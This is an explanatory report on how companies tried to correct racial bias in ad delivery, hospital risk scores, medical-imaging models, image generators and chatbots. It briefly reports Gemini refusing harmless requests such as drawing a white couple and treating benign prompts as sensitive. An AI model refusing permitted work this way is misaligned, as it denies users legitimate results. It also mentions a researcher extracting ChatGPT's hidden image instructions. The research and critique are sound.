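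Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once unlabelled. The ads were for hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Facebook's rules.

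Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average delivery of their VRS ads as the baseline, which favours VRS. But ads as different as those for golf and hair products could stay close to a shared average only if VRS was making the racial makeup of their audiences more similar.

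Meta had chosen to extend VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Of the people shown the hair-product ad, 60–65% were Black without VRS, 43–44% when the team labelled it as housing, and 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. Under the job and credit labels, its variance stayed above 10%. This part of the test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied VRS less strictly where it had no legal duty to meet a target.

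Across all the comparisons, VRS also reduced an ad's reach by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Meta could meet its targets this way because the targets set no minimum reach.

The targets have other weaknesses. They count impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. They also give small ads the same weight as large ones. In a sample of political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% of ads had 79% of the impressions. Meta could leave 19% of ads uncorrected and still meet the target for race at 10%, although there is no evidence that it used size to choose which ads to correct.

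When the Justice Department agreed the targets in January 2023, it announced that court supervision was due to run until June 27, 2026. Meta had to report every four months. The latest review on the department's case page is the fifth, from October 2024. The department last updated that page in January 2025, and prosecutors last updated their own page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, in the same month. There appears to be no public account of how VRS performed after that, or of whether Meta kept it once supervision was due to end.

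### Suppression with feedback

VRS is a suppression fix because it changes the bids but not Facebook's learned estimates of who will respond. Timmaraju and colleagues similarly classify it as "post-processing". The skew came back whenever Imana and colleagues left off the housing label, as one would expect if those estimates had not changed.

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) does not need a category of its own, but it handles unfamiliar inputs much better than a list of banned words or deleted fields. VRS measures the racial mix of each ad's audience and corrects it, so nobody at Meta had to predict that a particular picture would skew an ad towards white users. This works only if the ad carries the right label, the race estimates are good enough and the company keeps the targets strict.

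### The legal case for leaving race out

Companies have a strong legal reason to remove race from their models. Under the Fair Housing Act, treating people differently because of their race can itself be unlawful discrimination. In its complaint, the Justice Department accused Meta of using algorithms that relied partly on protected characteristics. A company that added race as an input, even to correct a skew, could face a similar accusation.

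US law also recognises *disparate impact*, in which a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group. Removing race gives a company less protection against this kind of claim, because a model can still cause harm without it. A health-risk score that excluded race, for example, still put Black patients at a disadvantage. In August 2019 HUD proposed to let a company defeat such a claim by showing that its model did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for race and was good at predicting something legitimate. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued from their results that this approach was flawed. A company could check each input and find no close proxy, even though the inputs together revealed race.

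The main argument against removal is that nobody can measure racial bias without information about race. Sapiezynski and colleagues needed voter records that listed race, and Meta needed estimates from surnames and postcodes. A company without such information can truthfully say it has found no racial skew even if one exists, because it cannot check.

VRS is a compromise in which Meta uses estimated race to measure results but not to make decisions about individuals. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if VRS succeeds, its effect is the same as using race directly. People who judge fairness by results will see that as a success, but those who object to any decision based on race may feel that Meta has only hidden its use of race. The court did not resolve this dispute, because it approved the settlement without any finding of liability.

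Imana and colleagues tested an alternative to VRS by dividing an ad's budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and running a separate campaign for each group. For the same money, this nearly always reached more people in every group than VRS did. But it requires someone to sort users by race and target ads accordingly, and ProPublica had shown in 2016 that advertisers could use similar targeting to exclude people.

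## Medical models: a corrected target and hidden race signals

Facebook's 2019 fix changed the inputs to its audience tool but not the tool's task. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) instead kept the inputs and changed the prediction target of a score that US hospitals use to find patients who need extra care. The score already left out race, yet it ranked Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of their care instead of their illness.

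Racial bias is harder to correct in models that read medical images. These models can detect a patient's race from scans in which doctors can't see it, and a correction that works at one hospital may not work at another.

### What the score got wrong

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

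Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked primary care doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%.

The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the health of people with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

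### How a cost target produced the bias

The manufacturer wanted to predict which patients would need the most care. A model has to be trained on something measurable, so the manufacturer chose each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The model learned which details of the previous year's insurance claims (such as age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs) were associated with high costs later.

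Costs depend on how much care people receive, and Black patients received less than white patients who were just as ill. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, as well as mistrust of the health system and prejudice among doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

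The model therefore gave lower scores to people whose records suggested that they would receive less care. It could do this without data on race because its inputs included past costs. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

A simplified model shows how much sicker a Black patient must be than a white patient to qualify for the programme. Suppose a white patient with *H* chronic illnesses costs *a* + *kH* dollars a year, and a Black patient with the same illnesses costs *d* dollars less. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least *c*, a white patient qualifies with (*c* − *a*)/*k* illnesses and a Black patient with (*c* − *a* + *d*)/*k*, which is *d*/*k* more. If each illness added $2,000 a year (an invented figure), the measured difference of $1,801 would mean that a Black patient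 needed about 0.9 more illnesses to qualify.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. Checking the predictions against actual costs would therefore not have revealed the bias, nor would more accurate predictions have removed it.

The manufacturer's choice to predict costs was still reasonable. The programmes exist partly to save money, and insurers already hold detailed cost records. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs.

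### Changing the target

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a retrained model would achieve.

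To test retraining, Obermeyer and colleagues built three models from the hospital's records. The models had different targets but used the same method and excluded race. For each model, the table shows the highest-scoring 3% of patients who were not in the training data. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
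|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The change made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but hardly affected how well it found patients with avoidable costs. Finding patients with avoidable costs matters more to the programmes, which mainly try to prevent the crises that put people in hospital.

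Doctors had done little to correct the original score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%. As with the British police searches, human review was a weak safeguard when the software had already selected the candidates.

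The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, but kept the inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

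When the paper appeared in October 2019, hospitals were not yet using the new target. The researchers were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and hoped to include an improved score in a future version. The 84% therefore measures how a trial version performed on past records, not a change in who received care.

The new target can also understate illness. A chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so someone who rarely sees a doctor may look healthy as well as having low costs. The tests covered only insured people, and uninsured people may have more undiagnosed illness. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend that developers map how such unmeasured factors affect their data. For instance, if nobody has measured access to care, the developers should state what they assume about its effect on costs.

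### Race in medical scans

The manufacturer could correct the risk score because the researchers had identified the faulty target. Models can detect race in medical images, but researchers do not know which features the models use.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe they can't do. They measured performance by AUC, as Dixon and colleagues did for toxicity classifiers. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also performed well on images from hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

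The researchers then degraded the images, and tested whether other information about the patients could explain the result.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of at least 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
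| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |

Models could still predict race better than chance from images of only 4 × 4 pixels. They also performed well on X-rays that the researchers had filtered until no anatomy was visible. Removing the brightest areas, such as bone, made little difference, and the models often did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

None of the explanations Gichoya and colleagues tested could account for the models' accuracy. No single part of the image held the information about race, so a developer could not simply delete it like a postcode from a table. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), concluded that making the images "colorblind" would probably fail, because hiding race meant damaging them too badly for doctors to use.

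*Reading Race* also tested a model trained only to find disease in chest X-rays. The researchers froze the model's internal features and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the disease model's features contained information about race.

Not every study has found such a strong signal. Gichoya and colleagues cite work by Jabbour and colleagues, whose model reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays, possibly because of how they trained it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and got worse at other institutions. The paper suggests the models inferred race from known differences between the patient groups.

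These results make it unlikely that every kind of scan reveals race equally well. But in *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that models could also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Gichoya co-authored that study too, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

### Correcting the bias at one hospital

A model can contain information about race without using it to make diagnoses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that encoded more demographic information also made less fair diagnoses. They used six public collections of chest X-rays and checked some of their findings on images of skin and eyes.

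| Collection | Location | Images | Records race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | No |

The team trained 3,456 models on the Boston images. Each model had one of four tasks: judging whether a scan was clear, or detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The main concern was *underdiagnosis*, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as wrongly calling a patient healthy. The patient may then get no treatment.

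For race, Yang and colleagues measured the fairness gap as

Fairness gap = |*U*(Black) − *U*(white)|

When the model judged whether a scan was clear, *U* was the share of ill patients it called healthy. When it looked for a particular disease, *U* was the share of patients with that disease whom it missed. The team calculated similar gaps for age, for sex, and for race and sex together.

They measured how much demographic information each model encoded much as *Reading Race* did, by freezing the model's internal features and training a simple model to predict race, age or sex from them. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.81 for race and sex together when classifying scans as clear or not. These correlations across many trained models do not prove that using race caused the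 errors.

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the gaps. ReSample and GroupDRO change how much weight each group's images have in training. DANN and CDANN make the model's internal features less informative about the group. While the model learns to diagnose, a second part of the network learns to predict the patient's group from those features, and training adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. Xia et al. used a similar idea to make a toxicity filter rely less on signs of African American English.

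Several of these methods worked well on Boston patients whose images the models had not seen. The rate at which standard models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN closed that gap with little loss of overall accuracy, and the team found similar improvements for other diseases and groups.

The improvements had a drawback. Among models that predicted whether a scan was clear, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a calibrated model gives 100 Black patients and 100 white patients a 30% risk, about 30 in each group are ill. A model cannot be calibrated for both groups and have the same error rates for both unless it is perfect or the disease is equally common in both. The cost-based risk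 score also showed that a calibrated model can still be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing.

### What happened at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on the other five collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable predictor of fairness elsewhere.

The team compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute. In five, the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but below 0.5. Fairness carried over better in the remaining eight. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs when fairness was measured by age, and −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung when it was measured by race and sex together.

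Retraining had changed what the models learned about patients, but hospitals elsewhere could not rely on the retrained models to be fair. This is a failure on out-of-distribution inputs, where a representational fix should do better than a suppression fix. Yang and colleagues did not compare their methods with suppression fixes, so their results do not show that suppression would have worked better.

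The difficulty may be that a model can achieve equal error rates in more than one way. It may stop relying on race, or it may keep relying on race while another error happens to cancel the effect. Either kind of model would look fair in Boston, but the second kind's errors might no longer cancel at a hospital with different equipment, patients and rates of disease.

Moving a model to a new setting can also harm one group more than another. Yang and colleagues trained a model at Stanford to identify clear scans, and it wrongly cleared ill men and women there at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the model further at Stanford would have done little to prevent this, because the gap there was already close to zero.

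Of the six collections, only those from Boston and Stanford recorded race, so the models trained in Boston had just one outside test of racial fairness. The tests in Maryland, Spain and Vietnam covered only age and sex.

### A better rule for choosing a model

A developer often must choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. The obvious rule is to choose the model with the smallest fairness gap on the available data. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with seven others, considering only models whose overall accuracy was close to that of the best standard model. For each rule, they measured how much larger the fairness gap was at the new site than if the developer had been able to test every model there before choosing.

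On average, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographic groups led to smaller gaps than choosing the model that had looked fairest in Boston. Of the training methods, DANN, which removes this information, did best. A model that encodes little about race is less able to use race as a shortcut, however race and disease are linked at the new hospital.

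This average covers 42 combinations of collection, task and demographic attribute. Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded race, so only eight of the 42 can involve race, alone or together with sex. The rule is promising for race, but most of the evidence for it comes from age and sex.

DANN changes which information the model keeps and leaves the image alone, so its success is consistent with the warning in *Reading Race* that race is hard to remove from images. Its success does seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that a language model became more biased when it stopped representing race. But the tasks differ, because detecting fluid around the lungs should not require information about the patient's race.

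Some diagnoses depend on demographic information. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should use sex to the extent that it affects the disease. Race may also affect illness indirectly, for instance through poverty, and that link can vary between places and over time. The team leaves the choice of whether to use race in this way to those who deploy the model. They also warn that forcing equal error rates can make a model worse for everyone.

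### Testing after the fix

Newer research supports the concern about transfer, though much of it is about accuracy rather than fairness. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from October 2025, reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of people without a disease whom they correctly clear) at outside sites. They still found more than 85% of cases in most of these tests. Training on data from several centres helped.

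Other researchers are trying to find bias before it enters the model. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) argue that few projects have made a substantial effort to correct health data itself. They propose a measure called AEquity, based on learning curves, which track how a model's performance changes as it receives more data. AEquity could help developers decide what to correct, but they would still need to test the finished model at new hospitals.

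According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration does not require outside testing of medical AI and relies on the developer's own assessment. They recommend that hospitals keep checking a model's results for each group after they start using it. A hospital can do this for race only if it records patients' race, and four of the six X-ray collections lack that information.

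## Image generators: adding diversity words to the prompt

A medical model can often work without using race, but an image generator can't draw a realistic person without giving them some skin colour. When a user asks only for "a CEO", the generator fills in the rest from patterns in its training pictures and their captions. To change what their generators filled in, OpenAI added words to the user's prompt and Google used a method it described only as tuning.

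### The default

In April 2022, OpenAI released a preview of DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that in OpenAI's preview material, the prompt "CEO" produced only images of white-looking men in business suits.

Other generators had similar defaults. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation. The prompt "a productive person" produced only white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced only people who appeared not to be white. So these generators could draw people of colour, but did so only for some roles.

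### OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique was applied "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation also did not measure whether the people suited the prompt.

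The announcement did not include an explanation of how the technique worked. Users found out by writing prompts that stopped mid-sentence. If the system adds "black" to the end of "a firefighter", the picture shows a Black firefighter. If it adds the same word to "a person holding a sign that says", the word completes the sentence and can appear on the sign.

Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried that second prompt and got a picture of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). Two similar prompts produced the words "FEMALE" and "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated pictures rarely contain coherent text unless that text is in the prompt.

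An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed users' inference, telling New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system instructed DALL-E 2 to add a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population".

Adding diversity words to the prompt was a suppression fix. Offert and Phan wrote in *A Sign That Spells* (2022) that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, called it a "band-aid" in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, but acknowledged that it made the results less biased.

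### Rewriting the whole prompt

In October 2023 OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT, where GPT-4 expanded short requests into detailed descriptions before sending them to the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in pictures that early testers generated were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people when it rewrote prompts. For example, Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* reports that a request for "a group of rich people" became a paragraph that began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people".

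OpenAI tested six ways of rewriting prompts and scored how closely each matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the tuned instructions and no second rewrite, a combination that scored 64.0. A second rewrite would have helped far more than the tuning did, but it would have made users wait longer. None of the six options changed the image model.

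OpenAI admitted that rewriting could also change a prompt's meaning, and that early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to things that weren't human. Words added to describe one person could also affect another. In one test, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist and gave only the guitarist's race. When the prompt described him as Asian, DALL-E 3 tended to make her look Asian too.

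*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. Under these instructions, ChatGPT had to specify each person's gender and ancestry and give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". This target differs from the world-population weights of 2022, and neither matches the make-up of any particular country or profession. In January 2024 a developer complained that a request about a girl named Kate making pizza with friends had returned an ethnic label for every child. Leben and his co-author found that the equal-probability rule was no longer in the instructions that month.

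### Gemini's soldiers and senators

Google began letting its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate results. One of Robertson's colleagues at The Verge asked for "a German soldier from 1943" and got pictures that appeared to show a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got what looked like Black and Native American women. The first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922.

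TRT World reported that another image showed a Black woman as an American founding father, but the Associated Press could not verify which prompts produced the pictures circulating online. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, Gemini returned almost exclusively white men. Google may already have been changing the system, since Gemini was refusing some historical requests.

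Gemini also refused harmless requests. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, it would not draw a white couple but did draw Chinese, Jewish and South African couples.

Google apologised on 21 February and paused the generation of all images of people the next day. Raghavan (2024) gave two causes on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

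Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, did not say whether Gemini added words to prompts, but many people assumed that it did. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian", much as OpenAI's system had. Gemini's introduction to the senators fits this explanation, since it described the pictures as "diverse", which suggests that the idea of diversity was already in the chatbot's text. The Gemini fix was probably a suppression fix, but Google's account leaves this uncertain because "tuning" could also mean training the model on examples.

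Google began letting users generate images of people again in late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. It still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. These limits guard against fakes and abuse but do not affect the accuracy of historical scenes.

### Two complaints

Much of the anger at Gemini came from people who thought Google was biased against white people. A former Google employee posted that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and included its results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman". Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Gemini's programming racist. Some critics accepted Google's aim and objected only to how the company pursued it.

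Robertson objects to the same pictures for a different reason. Showing Black and Native American women in a nineteenth-century Senate hides their exclusion from the real one. This makes the Senate look better than it was, so people who care about the history of racism have as much reason to object as Musk's followers do.

The other complaint is that the defaults were distorted before anyone corrected them. Most of the world's people are not white, and many productive people are women. Offert and Phan argue that the model accurately reproduced the whiteness that dominates Western images, so it was not making a statistical error. On this view, training a generator to match its training images more closely would preserve the problem. If a company removes a diversity rule, users still get a racial default inherited from the data.

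Both complaints can be right, because they concern different prompts. Few people would defend an image of a Black Nazi soldier, or a generator that can depict a productive person only as white. Prompts such as "an American woman" are harder, because a woman of any race would fit and the dispute is about the mix of races across many images.

One set of four pictures is weak evidence of bias. Suppose 60% of American women are white and an image generator samples them at random. About 13% of sets would then contain only white women, and 2.6% would contain no white women. To show that a generator is biased, a critic has to repeat the prompt many times.

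### Why a rule about frequencies fails

Suppose a rule gives each race a fixed share of the pictures whenever the prompt does not name a race. Its error on a prompt is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares and the right ones, calculated in the same way as the variance of Meta's ads. If the rule gives four groups 25% each and the prompt calls for soldiers who were all white, the error is ½ × (75 + 25 + 25 + 25) = 75%. Changing the shares lowers the error on some prompts but raises it on others. If one prompt calls for German soldiers in 1943 and another for Japanese soldiers in the same year, the two errors add up to at least 100%, whatever the fixed shares are.

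This rule treats "a CEO" and "a German soldier from 1943" the same way, because neither contains a racial term. The image model's training data probably links both to white men. The first link reflects who gets photographed and promoted, and the second is a historical fact, but the pictures don't show this difference, so a rule that overrides the first link also overrides the second. Section 1's hypothetical model that learned to show all groups equally often would make the same mistake.

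Applying a better rule would require working out whether the prompt refers to real people or to a group at a known time and place, and then estimating who belonged to that group.

| Prompt | Does it name a race? | What determines who should appear |
|---|---|---|
| A CEO | No | Nothing in the prompt, so a range is reasonable |
| The Founding Fathers | No | The identities of particular men |
| A German soldier from 1943 | No | The army and the date |
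| A US senator from the 1800s | No | The office and the date |
| An American woman | No | The country's population, if the user wants a typical sample |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Yes | The user's own words |

A simple exemption for historical prompts would not be enough. Two Black men served in the US Senate in the 1870s, so a rule that made every nineteenth-century senator white would also be slightly wrong. The right image also depends on the user's purpose, because an illustrator may want a historical scene with an invented cast. OpenAI's policy for its 2025 generator is to follow the user's stated choice even if the result is historically inaccurate.

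Some newer systems can look up the missing facts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web before it draws. The generator could use this to check who served in an army or a senate, but the system card reports no test of whether it does.

### Correcting the data or the model

OpenAI had also tried a representational fix on DALL-E 2's training data, though for gender and not race. It had found that removing violent and sexual pictures from the data made gender bias worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an experiment with two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data drew mostly men, while the one trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

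The filter had removed more pictures of women than of men. It cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filter itself might also be biased.

To correct this, OpenAI trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. It then gave each remaining picture a weight in training:

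Weight = *P*(unfiltered | picture) ÷ *P*(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The kinds of pictures that the filter often removed therefore count for more. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Doubling the weight of each remaining dog restores the balance.

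After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. Nobody had to list the affected groups or prompts beforehand. But the method removed only the bias the filter had added, so the model would probably still draw mostly men for "a ceo". OpenAI described bias in the original data as a harder problem it was still studying.

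The best published figures on race compare two whole systems. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into the language model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of both systems on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". To measure variety, OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times. The last row covers a separate set of prompts, such as "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI considered only one answer correct.

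| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White people, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, in pictures of individuals | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people, in pictures of individuals | 7% | 2% |
| White people, in pictures of groups | 81% | 64% |
| Prompts for individuals that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Pictures with the expected people, when only one answer was correct | 92% | 97% |

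GPT-4o drew a wider range of people and made fewer historical errors. A rule with fixed frequencies could not easily do both, because widening the range for doctors would also widen it for the founding fathers. GPT-4o seems to distinguish these two kinds of prompt better.

The variety was uneven, though, since the share of East Asian people fell. The measure of mixed results is also lenient, because 19 white doctors and one Black doctor count as mixed. If every DALL-E 3 picture had an independent 10% chance of showing someone who wasn't white, about 88% of prompts would have produced a mixture in 20 pictures. The actual figure was 52%, so the people of colour were probably concentrated in certain prompts, as one would expect if roles were stereotyped.

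These results cannot show that retraining fixed the bias. GPT-4o is a different kind of model from DALL-E 3, and OpenAI does not say whether hidden instructions or rewritten prompts contributed to the improvement. The company listed adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training as future work.

The DALL-E 3 figures date from more than a year after the equal-probability rule disappeared from ChatGPT's instructions, and 90% of the individuals were white. One would expect this result after the removal of a suppression fix. But OpenAI does not say which instructions were active during the test, and it has not published a comparable figure from when the rule was in force.

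### Image generators in 2026

OpenAI has since published less about race. Its system card for Images 2.0 (April 2026) covers sexual, violent and other prohibited content. Neither that card nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) gives a breakdown of the people the model draws by default or repeats the test of historical accuracy, so the cards don't show whether the 67% figure has changed.

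Small independent tests provide only weak evidence. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* compared images from neutral prompts with images from the same prompts plus an instruction to avoid bias. The neutral prompts produced the expected stereotypes, but the test used only 22 images, which the author classified alone and described as illustrative.

Late in 2025, journalists reported that Nano Banana Pro, Google's newer image model, produced "white saviour" images. When they asked for a volunteer helping children in Africa, it nearly always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children. The stereotype lies in who gives help and who receives it, and adding "diverse" to the prompt might not change those roles. A developer who checked only how often each group appeared would rate these pictures as diverse and miss the stereotype, because each contains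 both Black and white people.

Users still complain about the opposite problem. Popular AI cites a user of Adobe's Firefly who reported in September 2025 that the generator mixed ethnic groups in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. Such complaints come from people who noticed a fault, so they don't show how common it is.

Rewriting prompts can make a generator worse even when race is not involved. Popular AI describes a Microsoft Research study in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of its advantage. Users who have chosen every word lose control of the result, though those with only a vague idea may welcome the extra detail.

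OpenAI now lets developers see some of this process. When they request an image through its Responses API, the reply includes the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". A developer can send the same request many times and check whether the rewriting adds a racial term. If it never does, but the people pictured still vary in race, the variety must come from the image model or from a step the field doesn't show.

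## Chatbots trained against open racism

OpenAI and Google tried to correct their image generators' defaults with added prompt text and tuning. Chatbot developers rely more on alignment training, which appears to work on standard tests. For *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about members of different social groups without giving it the information needed to answer. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

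Questions that test chatbots for racism usually name racial groups, so they measure overt bias. Chatbots also receive messages from people who never mention their race but whose spelling and grammar suggest it. Researchers have looked for covert bias in how models judge dialect and which words they pair together.

### One message in two dialects

Sociolinguists study prejudice about speech with the *matched-guise* technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique to language models.

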